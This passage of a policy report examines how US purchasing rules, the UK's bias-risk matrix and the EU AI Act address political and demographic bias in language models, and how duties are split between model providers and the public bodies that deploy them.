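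The order describes one image model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, and another model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other groups. It defines DEI to include distorting facts about race or sex and discriminating on those grounds, but also incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget turned the order into purchasing rules in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The rules leave out the words "such as DEI" from the order's second principle. The table summarises what vendors have to disclose.

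| Agencies must request for every language model | Agencies may also request |
|---|---|
| A policy on acceptable uses | Training steps that affect accuracy, and system prompts |
| A summary of the model, the system or its data | Results and methods of bias tests, such as paired political prompts |
| Guides for users | Content filters, and changes made to satisfy other governments |
| A way for users to report outputs that break the principles | Changes by a reseller, such as further fine-tuning |

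New contracts must require compliance with both principles. Agencies should make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. They should amend existing contracts where practicable, and before extending them at the latest. The rules exempt national security systems, though the budget office encourages agencies to apply them there too. The rules expire in December 2027 unless the office extends them.

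These disclosures would not reveal the kind of imbalance that Ceron and colleagues found. The researchers could count political documents only because the developers had published the training data, whereas a vendor can meet the minimum requirements with a short summary of how it trained the model. The order also lets vendors comply with the rule on disclosing ideological judgements by publishing documents such as the system prompt. A provider that wants to satisfy one large customer will probably change that prompt or its post-training before it considers repeating pre-training.

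### Contracts in 2026

Agencies have put the rules into practice in different ways. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May, contains a full contract clause. A model's answers must not favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint unless a user asks for a particular perspective. Contractors must test for ideological and demographic bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and fix material bias at their own expense. If they don't, the department can withhold payment.

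The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for many agencies, took the opposite approach. According to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it published a first draft of its AI contract clause in March and a revised one in June after industry objected. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had complaints about the June draft.

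The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause drops most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that models are accurate and objective. They have seven days to report a material change that makes outputs more biased. The government can run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time.

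The original order made vendors pay the cost of removing a model if an agency ended the contract over a violation. The GSA clause caps this payment at 25% of the value of the affected order, so a vendor with a $2 million order would pay at most $500,000.

The Pentagon followed the order more closely. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that, in a 20 October memo, the department called compliance mandatory and supplied model wording for solicitations and contracts. Each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risk of its purchase.

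*White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) describes a complaint from civil society groups, including Hickok's own, that xAI's Grok breaks the order. The groups cited outputs that claimed a "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated arguments used by Holocaust deniers. As of March 2026, the government had taken no action and was expanding its use of Grok. xAI's 18-month contract dates from September 2025, so it could run until March 2027 without a neutrality clause unless agencies choose to amend it.

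### Arguments over neutrality

Supporters of the order have a reasonable case. People of every party pay for public services, and someone who asks a government chatbot about a tax credit should not receive a political argument. Changing the race of historical figures in response to an ordinary request is also a factual error, whatever the motive. Hickok supports the aim of nonpartisan tools and mainly wants stronger enforcement. Hickok's proposals are to replace vendors' own tests with independent ones and to review existing contracts.

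Other critics object to the standard itself. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organisations told the GSA that its June draft required "objectivity" and "historical accuracy" without explaining how to measure either. They warned that an administration could write its own test and use it to pressure developers. The final clause removed much of the language they objected to. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said that the government should test models for bias, but that "ideological content" means different things to different people.

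The two principles can also conflict. A model's statement that vaccines don't cause autism is true, but it disfavours a viewpoint, which the Energy Department's clause prohibits if read literally. An agency could avoid this by requiring neutrality only on questions of value and applying the first principle to questions of fact, but people also disagree about which questions are factual.

The word "intentionally" is another difficulty. If a model leans left because its web text does, its developer may not have intended any political judgement. But a developer that corrects the lean has to choose intentionally what balance to aim for. It could aim for equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents or for the views of the average voter, and these targets could produce quite different models.

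The order might also discourage work against discrimination. Brookings asks what a ban on "ideological dogmas such as DEI" means in practice, and argues that it surely can't require algorithms to discriminate. Discrimination by race or sex is part of the problem the order describes, so removing a CV tool's preference for White names should be acceptable. Adjusting the tool until it selects every racial group at the same rate is riskier, because an official could call that manipulation in favour of DEI. A vendor that studies dialect prejudice might hesitate to describe its work as a remedy for unconscious bias.

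These are predictions about how vendors will react, and the purchasing rules give vendors some reassurance. The Energy Department requires tests for demographic bias, and its pre-purchase assessments must cover civil rights. How much neutrality matters also depends on the use. For a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for example, the budget office considers truthfulness more relevant than ideological neutrality. It suggests that agencies may need more documentation for public-facing models.

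## How official rules rank uses of AI by bias risk and assign responsibility

The US purchasing rules apply the same two principles to every language model an agency buys. The UK government and the European Union instead consider how a model is used, so the same model can face light requirements in one office and heavy ones in another. The UK has published advisory questions that produce a risk level, while the EU has written a list of high-risk purposes into law.

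### The UK matrix

*AI Insights* sorts uses into four levels of bias risk in three steps:

1. The team finds a base level. A use starts at high if its output influences "protected-class decisions", such as job screening, loan approvals and medical triage, or if its content is public-facing. It starts at medium if the output reaches other people outside the organisation, and at low if it stays inside. If several answers apply, the highest level counts.
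2. The team checks for triggers. The level goes up one step if the content concerns age, social class or income, or politics, or if the output is open-ended rather than multiple-choice.
3. The team applies the requirements for the final level, which include the mitigations for the levels below it.

| Level | Main mitigations | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic instructions in the system prompt | A bias check before launch |
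| Medium | Worked examples in the prompt, filters for flagged terms, human review of unusual cases | BBQ questions, monthly automated tests |
| High | Fine-tuning on underrepresented groups, step-by-step reasoning, human involvement in decisions, counterfactual tests | Tests specific to the field, continuous monitoring |
| Critical | Reinforcement learning against bias, mandatory human approval, an appeal route | Monthly outside audits, automatic return to an earlier version if bias rises |

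The next table applies the steps to an internal code assistant, a chatbot that answers the public's questions about pensions, and a tool that summarises care records for social workers.

| | Code assistant | Pensions chatbot | Care-record summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influences protected-class decisions? | No | No, if it gives only general information | Yes |
| Public-facing? | No | Yes | No |
| Reaches other outside users? | No | Already counted as public | No |
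| Base level | Low | High | High |
| Triggers | Perhaps open-ended output | Age, income, open-ended output | Age, open-ended output |
| Final level | Low or medium | Critical | Critical |

The code assistant is the hardest to classify. Its suggestions are open-ended, and the guidance lists fill-in-the-blank answers as a risky format, so a strict reader would raise the assistant to medium risk and test it every month. Most teams would probably not raise the rating because of the format, since code for tasks such as sorting invoices leaves little room for stereotypes.

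The level for the care summary depends almost entirely on the first question. A council that thinks of its tool as a note-taker might answer that the tool influences no decisions. The summary would then start at low and finish at medium, two levels below critical. Newcastle's council records that its summaries inform assessments and care planning, so a tool like Newcastle's should start at high.

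### Problems with the levels

The guidance rates public-facing text, including marketing copy, as high risk to start with, the same level as a hiring decision. If a museum uses a language model to write posters, the open-ended output raises the rating to critical, so the museum needs a monthly outside audit. A CV screener that answers only yes or no stays at high, without the monthly audit, unless someone decides that graduation years make age part of its content.

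This happens because no base question leads to critical, so a use can reach that level only through a trigger. The triggers measure how likely bias is rather than how much harm it does. Almost everything a language model writes is open-ended, so most uses will end up one step above their base level whatever is at stake. Scoring the harm to each person separately from the number of people exposed would avoid ranking the posters above the CV screener.

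Some experimental evidence supports the open-ended trigger. The larger Llama 3 model showed more than twice as much gender bias when it continued a text freely as when it answered multiple-choice questions. But the list of triggers leaves out gender, race, disability and dialect, and researchers have found gaps for at least three of these.

### Retraining and prompts

The upper levels require changes to the model that a buyer often can't make. A council that uses a hosted model can't alter its weights unless the provider offers that service, and usually can't run reinforcement learning on it. The council can return automatically to an earlier version only if the supplier keeps that version available. Taken literally, the matrix would rule out most bought tools for summarising care records, but the guidance doesn't address this.

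The guidance is also unclear about when retraining becomes necessary. Its table requires fine-tuning for high-risk uses, while its text reserves model changes for critical ones. According to the guidance, as few as 30,000 examples from underrepresented groups can reduce bias scores significantly. A buyer would still have to check the effect on its own task.

Almost every buyer can use prompts to try to reduce bias. The guidance states that debiasing instructions "can significantly reduce stereotypical outputs", and rates prompting as a moderate reduction in bias with little loss of usefulness. The experiments described earlier justify much less confidence, because no debiasing prompt worked consistently across models.

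A team that follows the guidance might not notice that its prompt had failed. For medium-risk uses, the guidance names BBQ and two scores based on male- and female-associated words in the output, but none of these tests measures results on the team's own task. The guidance requires counterfactual tests only for high-risk uses, though they take little enough effort that a team could also run them for medium-risk uses, at least when the attribute is gender.

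Under the guidance, each organisation sets its own thresholds for acceptable bias and should record why it chose them and who approved them. This is reasonable because equal selection rates and equal error rates often conflict, but it means two councils could get the same test results for the same tool and reach opposite decisions.

### The EU's list of purposes

Most duties in the EU AI Act, passed in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. One way a system can fall into this category is by having a purpose listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, which covers eight areas. The table summarises four of them. The last column is an interpretation of the text, except for travel documents, which the list excludes by name.

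| Area | High-risk purposes include | A related use that seems to fall outside |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefits | Evaluating eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare; granting, reducing or reclaiming them | Answering general questions about benefits |
| Migration | Assessing the risk a traveller poses; assisting with asylum, visa and residence applications | Checking travel documents |
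| Employment | Targeting job adverts, filtering applications, evaluating candidates, monitoring workers | Drafting the text of an advert |
| Policing | Assessing who may offend or become a victim; judging the reliability of evidence | Transcribing an interview |

According to Recital 58 of the Act, systems for public benefits are on the list because they can seriously affect people's livelihoods and infringe rights such as non-discrimination. Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably have qualified, because it scored welfare applicants.

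Small differences in wording affect which systems the list covers. The migration entry covers systems that "assist" officials in examining an application, while the benefits entry covers systems that "evaluate" eligibility. A tool that summarises asylum files therefore fits the list more clearly than one that summarises care files, even if both use the same model in the same way.

The policing entry may not cover dialect and accent bias in interview transcription, because a tool that only transcribes doesn't clearly assess evidence. The list includes emergency triage but not hate speech detection on social networks. An X-ray tool can qualify by a different route, as a medical device that requires outside certification.

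A list is easier to apply than a set of questions, and it ranks hiring as riskier than museum posters, but it doesn't account for how many people a system affects. The high-risk rules cover a small employer's CV filter but not a public information chatbot that slightly misleads a million people.

### The exemption for preparatory tasks

A system with a listed purpose can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The European Commission's online copy of *Article 6* lists four conditions, any one of which can qualify a system for this exemption. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do only preparatory work for an assessment.

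The supplier of a care-summary tool could argue that a summary is preparatory, since a social worker makes the assessment afterwards. The Act's explanatory text supports this argument by giving file-handling software that processes text and speech as an example of preparatory work. But a summary that leaves out some of a woman's health needs, as Gemma's sometimes did, could greatly influence the assessment, so the argument is much stronger for a transcript.

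The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their health, behaviour or economic situation. Smart Check's risk scores were clearly profiling. It is less clear whether a tool evaluates someone's health when it chooses which of their problems to mention. The European Commission was due to publish guidelines with practical examples by February 2026, and it released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation in May.

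The provider decides whether its own system qualifies for the exemption, although it has a commercial reason to decide that it does. It must document its assessment, enter the system in an EU register and show the assessment to authorities that ask for it. In July 2026 the EU removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the register entry, so outsiders can see that a provider has claimed the exemption but will find it harder to tell why.

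The UK matrix and the EU list give quite different results for the three examples.

| Use | UK matrix | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Internal code assistant | Low or medium | Not high-risk |
| Pensions chatbot | Critical | Not high-risk, unless it assesses a person's eligibility |
| Care-record summary | Critical | High-risk, unless the exemption applies |

### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties for the listed purposes were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028. The official reasons were that technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the necessary authorities.

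A system already on the market before the new date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a CV screener in November 2027 could keep selling the unchanged product to new employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

The amending law doesn't specify whether replacing one language model with another counts as a significant change. It should count as one, because two models can describe the same person's needs differently. Otherwise a supplier could keep the same interface while replacing the part that produces the bias.

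Until the duties apply, someone turned down by a biased system has to rely on ordinary discrimination and data protection law. These laws can be powerful, but the person first has to suspect that something went wrong.

### Data rules and rights assessments

According to *High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, providers of high-risk systems must use training, validation and test data that meet quality criteria once the duties apply. Article 10 of the Act requires them to examine this data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system is for.

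These rules suit a system like Smart Check, whose developer chose the past cases it learned from. They are harder to apply when a small company builds a screening tool on a large provider's language model. The company can examine its own test data, but it has probably never seen the trillions of tokens the model was trained on.

Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring the company and its model supplier to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the company needs to comply with the Act. Since July 2026 the law has listed breaches of this duty as punishable by fines, but the duty starts only when the other high-risk rules do. A start-up will still have little bargaining power against a company the size of OpenAI.

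A deployer can also legally become a provider. If an agency uses a general chatbot to sort benefit applications, it takes on the provider's duties for that system. The original provider must then share technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating in advance that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence to this effect in the terms of use could leave the agency with the provider's duties but without the information.

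Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most listed high-risk systems. They must describe how they will use the system, who it will affect, how it could harm them, and how people will oversee it and handle complaints. The 2026 amendments let them reuse parts of their data protection assessment.

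This assessment doesn't require an experiment. An agency could write that its summaries might understate women's needs and that staff will check them, without ever comparing a pair of summaries. The assessment may still help by making someone consider the risk of bias before signing a contract, but it can't establish whether the bias exists.

The amended Act makes testing for bias legally easier. Providers and deployers may now use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health records, when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. They must first show that synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough, and they must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. For everyone except providers of high-risk systems, the European Union added that this permission "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

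One safeguard, which bars other parties from receiving or accessing the sensitive data, could hinder good tests. An agency holds the case records and its supplier holds the system, so the two would have to arrange a test in which the records never leave the agency's control.

### Duties of foundation model providers

The Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models" and gives their providers separate duties, which began in August 2025. Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, publish a summary of its training content and have a copyright policy. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to keep the technical documentation or give those companies this information, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

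The technical documentation must cover methods for detecting "identifiable biases" in the data, "where applicable". This is the Act's most direct reference to bias in foundation models. But the authorities receive this documentation only on request, and the list of information for companies that build on the model doesn't repeat the phrase.

Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include large-scale harm to fundamental rights. The EU's voluntary code of practice names four risks that its signatories must always assess: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It mentions non-discrimination only among further examples to consider. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how signatories should divide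 the work of overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risks among people within their own organisations, so it doesn't cover what deployers should do.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on providers of foundation models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict or withdraw it, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

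The Commission's AI Office also supervises many systems that a company builds on its own model. It can inspect premises, order access to a system and impose daily penalties. When the model and the system come from different companies, national authorities usually supervise the system. They also gained powers in August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that a country can begin enforcement only once it has set up its authority. Neither the AI Office nor a national authority can enforce the high-risk rules on bias until those rules apply.

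| Who | Main duty concerning bias | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model provider | Document methods for detecting bias in data, where applicable; explain the model's limitations to companies that build on it | August 2025 |
| Provider of a listed high-risk system | Examine data for bias and act on it; report performance for particular groups in the instructions, "when appropriate" | December 2027 |
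| Public deployer of a listed high-risk system | Assess the risks to people's rights | December 2027 |

The Act therefore doesn't clearly oblige the provider of a foundation model to test it for discrimination, or to tell a deployer the result if it does. A regulator could argue that a known bias is a "limitation", but information about limitations goes to the company building the system, not to the agency that uses it. The provider of a high-risk system will have a firmer duty, though the phrase "when appropriate" could allow it to report only an overall accuracy figure.

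Equality bodies may be able to find out more by asking the national authority for documents that the Act requires, which the authority can obtain from the provider or deployer. These documents will help only if someone has measured the bias and written it down.

### Advice to public bodies

*Algorithmic bias risk management* (Bogdanov, Etti and colleagues, 2025), a method published by Estonia's justice ministry, instead makes the system's owner responsible for the work. The owner's team describes how people will use the system and writes out 10 to 30 ways it could cause harm. Each member privately scores the likelihood and impact of each one, so that the first score doesn't sway the others. The team then scores the risks again as if its remedies were in place, and someone with the authority to accept risk makes the final decision.

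This method suits bought systems better than the UK matrix does. It allows for missing information about training data and suggests commissioning a test. An owner that can't change the model can replace it, adjust its settings or add human checks. The team also records whether the model runs on the organisation's own computers or through a supplier's service, because a supplier could change the model without notice. The method's weak point is its scoring, because a team that has never seen a gender gap in summaries may rate one as unlikely.

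*Fragile Foundations* (Washington, 2025), a report for Germany's Bertelsmann Stiftung, places more responsibility on the earlier stages of AI development. It addresses organisations that serve the public good, including social services and charities. One of its examples is a chatbot from Austria's employment agency that steered women towards cooking or nursing and men towards IT. Washington traces many such failures to uncurated training data and calls for carefully chosen datasets, outside evaluation and library-style documentation of data collections.

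Better documentation would help deployers whatever the cause of a bias. The case for curating training data is less certain, because changing the training text in the DataDecide experiments often moved different bias scores in opposite directions, and much of Washington's evidence comes from interviews with experts. A charity can't curate a commercial model's training data, though it can favour suppliers that disclose more.

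*AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the UK's Open Rights Group, argues that members of the public should not have to discover and challenge harmful systems themselves. Its eight proposals would give that job to the state and its suppliers. The proposals include an assessment before deployment, regular audits, compulsory incident reports, expiry dates for high-risk systems and an independent regulator.

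For foundation models, the most useful of these proposals is to authorise each use separately. A council that had approval to transcribe meetings would need a new assessment before using the same tool to summarise care needs. Under a single approval of the model, that change of purpose would go unassessed. Separate authorisation would create a lot of paperwork, so it would work best if harmless uses such as code suggestions needed only a short form.

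### Providers or deployers

One argument for putting duties on providers is that only they can see the training data, change the model and compare its training stages. A single correction by the provider could also reach every customer. It would be wasteful for every council using the same care-notes tool to run the same basic tests. Most deployers now adapt models by prompting, which leaves much of the original bias in place, so they depend heavily on what the provider has done.

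A provider can't foresee every use, and a general test may miss the bias that matters or, as with Llama 3, find a bias that doesn't show up in care notes. A provider that has to guarantee fairness in every setting might also ban sensitive uses in its terms of service, which would protect the provider more than the public.

Deployers know how a decision affects people. They hold the records, write the prompt, choose the threshold and decide how much staff rely on the output. In Amsterdam the bias came mostly from the city's own cases and choices, and no upstream provider could have corrected it. A deployer can also stop using a system when no other remedy works.

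But many deployers lack the staff, data or bargaining power to do this well. Making them legally responsible without giving them information mostly just assigns blame. A small hospital, for example, may have too few patients from one group to measure an error rate for that group. An employer can't see whether all other employers are rejecting the same applicants.

The fairest division gives each duty to whoever can carry it out. Providers should publish test results for common sensitive tasks, name the exact version they tested and warn customers before changing it. The company that builds a system should test the whole product, including its prompts. Deployers should run a counterfactual test on their own cases and watch the results after launch. A shared public body could do this for deployers too small to do it themselves.

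Neither the UK matrix nor the EU Act requires all of this, but a public buyer can put most of it in a contract now, as the US Energy Department has done with bias tests.
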